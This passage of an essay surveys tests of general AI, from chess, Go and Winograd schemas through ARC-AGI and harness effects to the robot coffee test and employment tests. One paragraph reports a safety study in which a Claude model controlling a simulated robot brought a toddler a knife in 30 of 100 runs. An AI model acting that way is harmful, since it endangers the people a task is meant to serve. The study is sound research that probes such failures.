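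The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Computers have since proved important new theorems too, also long after Simon's deadline. In *Citation Needed for Your Prediction About Chess*, a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport about the source of the forecast, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would make again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because he was right that a machine would become the strongest chess player but wrong about when.

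Deep Blue worked by search and evaluation. It searched a tree of possible games, starting with every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. The tree soon became too large to follow to the end, so the program stopped at some depth and gave each position it had reached a number based on such things as the pieces left and the safety of the kings. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would take the branch with the highest number on its own turns and that the opponent would take the branch with the lowest. It played the move with the best guaranteed result.

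A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) means examining 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two positions a second. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, not quite enough to look seven half-moves ahead. Chess programs search deeper by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative. At best this roughly doubles the depth, to about thirteen half-moves.

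In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Such a program might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis considered the guess while Deep Blue was still improving. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he pointed out that Deep Blue could not explain what checkmate was, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

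Davis, writing after Kasparov won the 1996 match, thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the machine was weak and exploited it, which Deep Blue could not do. Kasparov lost the rematch, so that ability was no longer enough to win at chess. Davis had expected this, but held that the ability would still matter everywhere else. Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's win. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that we learned nothing from the machine about how people play. That may be true, but his 1979 guess about what a machine would need in order to win was wrong.

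I. J. Good thought a grandmaster-strength chess program would bring ultra-intelligence very close, and he was wrong for the same reason. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, but ultra-intelligence did not follow.

### Go

Deep Blue's approach did not carry over to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each player means considering nearly 4 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Go positions are also harder to evaluate. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the rest of the board.

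Experts therefore expected a long wait. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. In January 2016, when Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, its researchers wrote that people had thought this was at least a decade away. Two months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

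AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to decide where to look. One network learned from the games of strong human players to suggest a few promising moves. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself and becoming more likely to choose moves that led to wins. Another network learned to estimate who would win from the position alone. With this guidance, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. AlphaGo learned what to value in a position, whereas IBM's engineers and chess advisers had largely decided this for Deep Blue.

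In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to teach itself chess, Go and shogi from only the rules, though each trained copy played only its own game. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) credits AlphaGo's mixture of self-play and reinforcement learning with great influence on later research. It also says that nobody believed chess and Go were essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. But before computers mastered chess, Newell, Good and Hofstadter had all thought that mastering it would show something close to general intelligence.

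### Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test that almost every adult can pass. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example Terry Winograd used in 1972. In the best-known item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

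The test seemed to require common sense because the grammar is the same in both versions. A reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. Levesque also ruled out sentences that simple word associations would solve. He would have rejected one in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Testers picked one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" would be right half the time on average. Levesque thought the test would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to cheat on.

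The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place at a conference in 2016. The first round had 60 questions about pronouns, mostly from published books, and the second was to use Winograd schemas. To win $25,000, a system had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come close to human performance. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people tested beforehand on a larger pool of questions gave the intended answer 91% of the time. Four teams entered six systems. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by the same researchers, reports a best score of 48%, or 58% after they corrected a punctuation fault in the input. No system reached the second round. The organisers offered another contest in 2018 but never ran one, and the sponsor withdrew the prize, according to the website of Commonsense Reasoning,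 the group behind the contest.

Progress came quickly once researchers turned to language models. In 2018 these models still did no better on one version of the task than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. In 2011 the AI researcher Ed Hovy had told one of the organisers that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

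Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's organisers, concluded that the organisers had wrongly assumed a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people do. Models trained on enough text could often find the answer from patterns in the language. Some questions were also easier than intended, since simple word associations solved 37 of the 273. Other researchers found that scores fell sharply once they tightened the marking and corrected for such flaws and for overlap with the training data.

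Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011, saying he expected the challenge to attract clever engineers who would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without making progress on understanding. Others had suggested requiring systems to explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations, and later conceded that this made a good score weak evidence of common sense. The small number of questions also weakened that evidence. A hundred are plenty to tell a system that scores 50% from one that scores 95%, but far too few to cover what people know about objects, families, crafts and money.

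### ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test that he hoped could not be solved by memorisation or by training for the task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old ones should not help.

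The early results suggested that Chollet had succeeded. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the nonprofit that now runs the tests, the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules. Over the next four years, language models improved greatly on other tasks but barely on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2024 contest, a system that retrained itself on each puzzle's examples, scored 53.5%. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering. The foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that pinpointed when this ability arrived.

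ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each puzzle instead of thirty seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in 2025 scored 24%. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the grand prize, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% as the best score.

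By then the foundation doubted that high scores from the leading companies' models were as meaningful as before. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles then closely resemble ones the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the colour names for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

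ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of controls and receives no instructions, so it must discover how the game works and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished, which is the basis for its claim that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

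The score depends on efficiency. For each level, testers divide the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the machine used, then square the result. A machine that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1%. At launch, the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, on games the foundation keeps hidden.

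### Why the same model has two scores

A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each new screen, sends its moves to the game and controls how much of its past work it can see. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards its private reasoning after every move. A person playing this way would have to play an unfamiliar game from their notes, with no memory of their earlier thinking. The other harness, the provider adapter, keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long.

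ARC Prize ran the model at six settings for how much it reasons before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the adapter, but without the adapter the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests that the model mostly loses points because it has to work out the game again on each move. ARC Prize also found that once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, so the missing points probably come from levels the model never solved rather than from inefficient play.

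The 99.9% does reflect what the model can do, because the adapter contains no information about the games and keeps the model's own thoughts, as a human player's memory does. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the same model did much worse in the benchmark's own software. This is a fair warning about comparisons, since anyone ranking models from different companies needs the same set-up for all of them.

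A harness written for particular games can supply much of the skill. In the foundation's early tests, one such harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI had an interest in showing that memory explained its poor results, but its July experiment is consistent with ARC Prize's later one. Preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long histories raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

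With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Despite the AGI claims of September 2026, it still holds, as it did at the launch, that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike the real world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

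### The arrival and indicator records

Some forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Simon assumed that early progress would continue at the same pace, and a computer became chess champion thirty years later than he predicted. AlphaGo came almost a decade earlier than experts expected, because they based their forecasts on existing methods and it used a new one. Levesque and his colleagues set no date for their test. In 2016 the technology seemed far from passing it, but it passed three years later. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

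Chess and Go were poor indicators of wider progress, because Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go. The Winograd result is harder to judge. The systems that passed in 2019 had usually had extra training on similar questions, and in 2022 Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that language models could reason with common sense consistently. Yet the general models of 2026 come from the same approach of training on vast amounts of text, with much more computing power and further training added. Passing the test was weak evidence of what the 2019 systems could do, but in hindsight it was an early sign of how far the approach would go.

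Now that general models exist, the machine that passes usually has wide abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model that saturated ARC-AGI-3 also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But we know about those abilities from other tests, and the pass itself is weaker evidence of them than it looks. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system prepared for the contest. If that system counts as narrow, and scores roughly approximate the chance of passing, the odds rule gives 99.9 ÷ 72.56, or about 1.4, for GPT-6 Astra with its adapter, and about 0.9 for its standard score. These figures are also rough because the contest used a separate set of hidden games, but a test that a purpose-built system can nearly pass does little to tell a general machine from a narrow one.

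## The coffee test and other tests in the physical world

Purpose-built systems have done well at the games and puzzles described so far. Supporters of the coffee test expected such systems to fail it, because engineers cannot prepare a robot for a kitchen they have never seen.

### From Wozniak's remark to a test

Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as telling a Brazilian technology magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He reasoned that people take ten or twenty years to learn everything the task involves, from finding their way round a house to recognising what might be a coffee machine. Two months later, Vizard's *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2007) reported that he was nonetheless enthusiastic about robotics and hoped users would one day program robots easily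 for specific tasks.

The remark was a prediction, and it became a test in 2009, when Ben Goertzel and the engineer Itamar Arel organised a meeting at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap to AGI. The participants looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit best known for promoting nanotechnology, published *AGI Roadmap meeting*, which contains one participant's full script for a "Wozniak Test".

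In the script, the robot starts outside a typical house or flat. It rings or knocks, explains itself to the householder and goes in once invited. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The author guessed that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could do this in the vast majority of homes.

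In the shorter version now in circulation, the robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee and learning what the buttons do. MIRI's 2013 list included a version like this. The shorter version leaves out the conversation at the door, the householder's taste and the second room. It also drops the rule that the householder must be a stranger to the team, so a company could choose a convenient house.

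Neither version specifies how many homes to test. One success would be weak evidence that a robot could succeed in "the vast majority" of homes. Success in all of 20 randomly chosen homes would be reasonable evidence that its true success rate was above about 86%, because a robot with an 86% success rate would succeed in all 20 only about 5% of the time.

### What makes each step hard

To enter the house, the robot must move its whole body through the doorway while controlling a door that may swing back. Legs make this riskier. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a two-legged robot often needs fast, forceful movements to stay upright, which makes it dangerous to anyone nearby. Wheels are safer, but *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) notes that a wheeled robot cannot climb stairs or step over clutter.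 Talking to the householder, a serious obstacle in 2009, is now one of the easiest parts because language models can do it.

To find the kitchen and the coffee, the robot must search without a map, often for things it cannot see, such as a packet in a closed cupboard. Recognising an unfamiliar coffee machine has become much easier. Holson says developers now start from models trained on text and images, which contain a good deal of knowledge about teapots, water and why someone would put water in a teapot. Newman thinks picking an object out of a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it remain unsolved.

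Handling the objects may be the hardest step. The human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has some 17,000 touch sensors. Newman reports that some robot hands have more joints than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but no robot hand yet combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Many developers use no touch sensors. They mount a camera near the fingers, and the control software judges force from how the rubber fingertips and the object deform. Holson had expected jobs such as turning a key to require force sensors, and was surprised that cameras were enough.

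Mistakes also accumulate. If a robot does each of five steps correctly 90% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it finishes the job 59% of the time (0.9^5). To finish 90% of the time, it needs to do each step correctly about 98% of the time. The success rate will be higher if the robot can correct its mistakes, for example by picking up a dropped spoon, and lower if a mistake in one step makes later steps harder.

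### Moravec's paradox

Most of these steps are trivial for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but far less time for abstract reasoning. People use the older skills without conscious effort and so underestimate how hard they are. In Holson's example of making tea, it is easy for a machine to put the steps in order but hard for it to pick up and fill the teapot.

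Another explanation is the limited supply of training data for robots. Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, a paper from Apple, note that people produce huge amounts of text and video as a by-product of writing and filming. No everyday activity produces recordings that pair a robot's view and an instruction with the exact movements needed. Companies therefore pay people to operate robots remotely, which takes at least an hour of labour for every hour of data. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to produce such data.

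Robots might stay clumsy for a very long time if evolution were the whole explanation, but companies can fix a shortage of data. The recent results below favour the data explanation, although they show how much data each improvement takes.

The same model can behave much worse when controlling a robot than it does in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), research from an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary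 use.

### The student, furniture and physical Turing tests

Language models, which have no body, have done much of the academic work in Goertzel's robot college student test. In 2023 psychologists at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to their department's online exams under invented students' names. Markers flagged only about 6% of the submissions, and the answers earned higher grades on average than those of real students. The exams did not cover the rest of a degree, which includes practical classes, group work and several years of continuous study in which each course builds on the last.

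In the IKEA test, a machine must control a robot to build flat-pack furniture from its parts and instructions. In 2018 researchers in Singapore had two industrial robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The researchers wrote the order of assembly themselves, so the robots did not have to work it out from the instructions.

Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, described a "physical Turing test" in 2025. A machine passes if someone leaves a messy house, comes home to find it clean and dinner on the table, and cannot tell whether a person or a machine did the work. The judge sees only the result, so a robot controlled remotely by a person would pass.

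### What companies have shown

Several companies have filmed robots doing parts of the coffee test. In January 2024 the robot maker Figure released a video of its humanoid putting a pod into a coffee machine, closing the lid and pressing the button, after about ten hours of training. In January 2026 Figure showed a robot walking around a kitchen while emptying and refilling a dishwasher, which the company said the robot did without human control. In late 2025 the company Sunday introduced a wheeled robot with videos of it loading a dishwasher and making a shot of espresso. In each case the company chose the kitchen and the footage.

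Newman explains why such videos are poor evidence. The company may have filmed the one success in 100 attempts, arranged the scene to avoid what the robot cannot do, or edited the footage to make the robot look faster and more reliable. Even a robot that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Newman gives more weight to public competitions such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, where he saw both impressive feats and spectacular failures.

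Continuous footage also does not rule out a hidden operator. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, describes an uncut video from November in which a humanoid unpacks ingredients, cooks a burger and tidies up. The video runs at four times normal speed, and the founder, Alexander Koch, said that a remote human operator guides the robot's AI at different levels. The video shows that the robot's body can do these tasks, but not how much of them the AI can do alone.

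Holson's contest gives a better idea of progress because an outsider set the tasks. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges for robots, which he demonstrated himself. He expected some of the easy ones to be done within a month or two and the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, had done 11 of them. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) lists tasks such as washing a greasy frying pan, turning a small key in a lock and opening a thin plastic bag. The company says all the runs were autonomous. Its robot could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because the gripper was too wide, which better software would not fix.

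The company had people operate the robot through a task hundreds of times, then trained a model on the recordings. Holson thinks the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality takes roughly ten times as much data. The contest therefore shows that companies can teach a robot a new chore quickly, but the coffee test measures whether it can do the chore somewhere new.

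### Measured trials

The best trial of robots in unfamiliar homes is Apple's test of HALO, a system that controls a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall. Hu and colleagues tested it in six real home environments that had not been scanned or used in training. They trained it on 300 hours of simulated movement in 1,000 computer-generated living rooms, offices and bedrooms. In HALO, one model breaks a request into subtasks, another plans the next five seconds of movement about three times a second, and a third adjusts the joints 50 times a second.

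The robot attempted each of six tasks ten times in each of six homes, for a total of 360 trials. It also attempted three sequences of tasks, ten times each, in a single home. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Task | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a named object | 98% | 92% |
| Sit on a chair | 84% | 85% |
| Side-step through a half-open door | 91% | 93% |
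| Crouch under a table | 95% | 100% |
| Crawl under a table | 84% | 90% |
| Push a box | 93% | 88% |
| **Average of the six** | **91%** | **91%** |
| Door, then walk to an object | 71% | 100% |
| Crouch, then sit | 73% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | 64% | 50% |
| **Average of the three sequences** | **69%** | **70%** |

The 91% is strong evidence that a robot can now move about rooms it has never seen. But the robot did not pick anything up, and its training included no kitchens. Stopping within a metre of an object counted as reaching it, and moving a box 30 centimetres counted as pushing it. HALO's results therefore provide evidence about the navigation part of the coffee test, but very little about making the coffee.

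Errors accumulated when the robot performed tasks in sequence. If the three parts of the last sequence were independent, the single-task rates would predict success in about 81% of real attempts, but the robot succeeded in five of ten. In three of the five failures, it didn't see the box because it finished crouching with its head turned away. The researchers suggest teaching the robot to turn and search, as a person looking for coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen does constantly.

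In simulation, HALO sat down successfully 43% of the time after training in one room, 64% after 10 different rooms, 81% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. Most of the gain came from the first hundred rooms, which suggests that unfamiliar furniture is a smaller obstacle than unfamiliar handheld objects.

Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a much worse figure, an 88% failure rate on household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K runs in simulation, so the figure describes software controlling a virtual robot, and even a mostly finished chore counts as a failure. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time because the tasks are short and well defined. The coffee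 test is more like the long chores in BEHAVIOR-1K.

Real robots can be very reliable when the job never changes. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that the French company Gobano ran a robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry and recorded a 99.5% success rate. The robot worked at 68% of a person's pace and folded only white towels.

### Robots in customers' homes

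Some robots now work in the homes of paying strangers. In July 2026, Tau Robotics launched a cleaning service in San Francisco that costs $30 an hour. *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (Stone, 2026) quotes Koch as saying that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (Shenzhen Daily, 2026) describes a service in which a robot tidies toys, wipes surfaces and changes bin liners while a human cleaner does the deep disinfection and talks to the customer. A three-hour visit costs 74 yuan (about $11), roughly half the usual price.

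Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes the case closest to the conditions of the coffee test. The company Gatsby picked a customer at random from its San Francisco waiting list and sent a humanoid robot, which worked in the apartment for about three hours with no human cleaner present. But the company made an exception for the harder parts of a job, so the visit does not show that the robot worked without human help.

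Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported in February that the company 1X was taking orders for its household humanoid, Neo, at $20,000 or $499 a month. DeGeurin writes that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls Neo as it attempts chores.

No robot is known to have passed the coffee test as originally described, working alone in the unprepared home of someone unconnected with its makers. Robots have entered strangers' homes, moved around unfamiliar rooms and made coffee, but no single robot is reported to have done all of this in one visit without a human operator.

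### Past forecasts of household robots

Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive and plotted each against the year it was made. In their summary, robotics is always "about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

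General household robots have not arrived, so every forecast that has come due was bound to be too early, and no forecast can yet be shown to be too late. The plot is more useful as evidence that the expected wait has stayed at around ten years for decades, which suggests that forecasters learned little from earlier mistakes. The researchers think the robots are now coming, and compare earlier forecasters to the boy who cried wolf.

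Holson, by contrast, has shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, because useful work in human spaces became plausible sooner than he expected. He still allows for a long delay between a demonstration and a product. Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

High prices may delay the use of robots even after they can do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The estimate covers paid work, but a household deciding whether to buy a $20,000 robot faces a similar calculation.

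### The arrival and indicator records

Whether Wozniak was wrong depends on the version of the test. Figure's robot made a cup of coffee less than seventeen years after he said that no robot ever would, but no robot has passed the scripted version in the nineteen years since his prediction. The script included no date for when a robot would pass, so it can't be scored as a forecast. However, Muehlhauser's 2013 list ranked the coffee test as easier than both the robot college student test and the employment test. AI has since passed many university exams and done many kinds of paid desk work, but has not passed the coffee test. Muehlhauser's ranking underestimated the difficulty of physical work, as Moravec's paradox would predict.

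The coffee test has so far produced only failures, and these have been poor evidence about AI's intellectual ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does research-level mathematics even though robots still fail the test. Anyone who treated passing it as a necessary sign of AGI would have missed most of what AI has learned to do since 2022.

A pass might also show less than the test's designers hoped. They thought the shortcut of preparing a robot for many different kitchens would cost too much, but recording people at work has made it cheaper. A company could pay for demonstrations on the most common coffee machines, in enough kitchens, to train a robot that makes coffee nearly everywhere but can't do similar tasks, such as making toast.

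Some evidence supports the designers' view. Physical Intelligence taught its robot many chores by further training one general model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also report that OpenAI's Astra, which was not built specifically for robots, has beaten leading specialised models at handling objects. If a model like that made coffee in strangers' homes without special training in kitchens, that would be good evidence of wide ability. A tester could then check for this ability by asking the robot to do another chore that its makers had not known about.

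## The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed measuring machines against all the work that people do for pay. This covers much more of what people can do than a single surprise chore would. His test has influenced AI companies more than most of the others have, because they hope to sell machines that do such work. It is hard to score because the result depends on whether the scorer counts tasks, jobs, hours or money.

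### Nilsson's proposal

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article in AI Magazine, Nilsson claimed that a machine with real human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay, and suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his measure of progress, the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that machines can perform acceptably, and treats the coffee test as a special case of it. Because the result is a fraction, it can show progress long before any machine passes. The standard for each job is also modest, since acceptable performance is enough.

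Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as an employer trains a recruit. He did not want engineers to raise the fraction by building a separate machine for each job. Doing so would turn the test into a measure of mechanisation. The share of American workers employed on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% a century later, largely because of tractors, harvesters and other machines with no intelligence.

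Farming also shows a problem with using a current list of jobs. Once machines do a job, employers stop hiring people for it, and it drops off the list. Someone who drew up a new list every ten years might find each time that machines could do almost none of the jobs on it, however much work they had already taken over. Using a fixed list from a stated year avoids this.

### Later versions of the test

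Nilsson's successors kept the link to paid work but changed what the machine must do and how well it must do it.

| Version | What the AI must do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable work |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than people |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 | Make $1 million on a retail website from $100,000 | Money earned |
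| Ben Mann, 2025 | One job, for one to three months | The employer wants to hire it |
| Andrew Ng, 2026 | Learn and do remote work over several days | As good as a skilled person |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's version because the AI must beat people and work with little supervision, but looser because "most" lets it fail at nearly half of the work. The charter does not specify whether to measure work in hours, wages or profits, or whether physical work counts. These gaps mattered more once OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI financial consequences.

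Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted a test of what an AI can get done in the world. He proposed telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to choose a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate and run the marketing, needing people only for a few approvals. The test needs no judge because the bank balance shows the result. But one success could be luck, and most competent adults would fail. The test would also become harder as machines improved, because thousands of AI sellers would compete away one another's profits. In 2025 Anthropic tried something much smaller, letting Claude run a shop in its office. Claude lost money, partly by giving discounts and selling metal cubes below cost, though later versions did better.

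Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test". An employer takes on a contractor for one to three months, without knowing that it is a machine. If the employer then decides to hire it, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would say transformative AI had arrived when machines pass for about half of jobs, weighted by money. A trial of months exposes failures that a single task would miss, such as forgetting what a colleague asked for three weeks earlier. But, as in the Turing test, the machine has to hide its strengths, because finishing a long report in two minutes would give it away.

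Ng's "Turing-AGI test", from January 2026, comes closest to Nilsson's idea of a machine that people can teach. A judge designs several days of work that a machine or a skilled person could do through a computer with internet access. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The test covers learning on the job, which the benchmarks below leave out, but it excludes physical work.

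### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies the employment test to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) paid freelancers, mostly on the marketplace Upwork, for samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. The final set has 240 projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

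Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Because nearly every project failed at first, chance alone could produce agreement that high. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on the few successes matters more, especially as the success rate rises.

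The table shows some of the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard, with the number of projects that each rate implies.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

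In early July, Clark (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, but the official figure is now 15.8%. The difference is less than one project. Sampling error matters more, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 21% if the 240 projects were a random sample of such work. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

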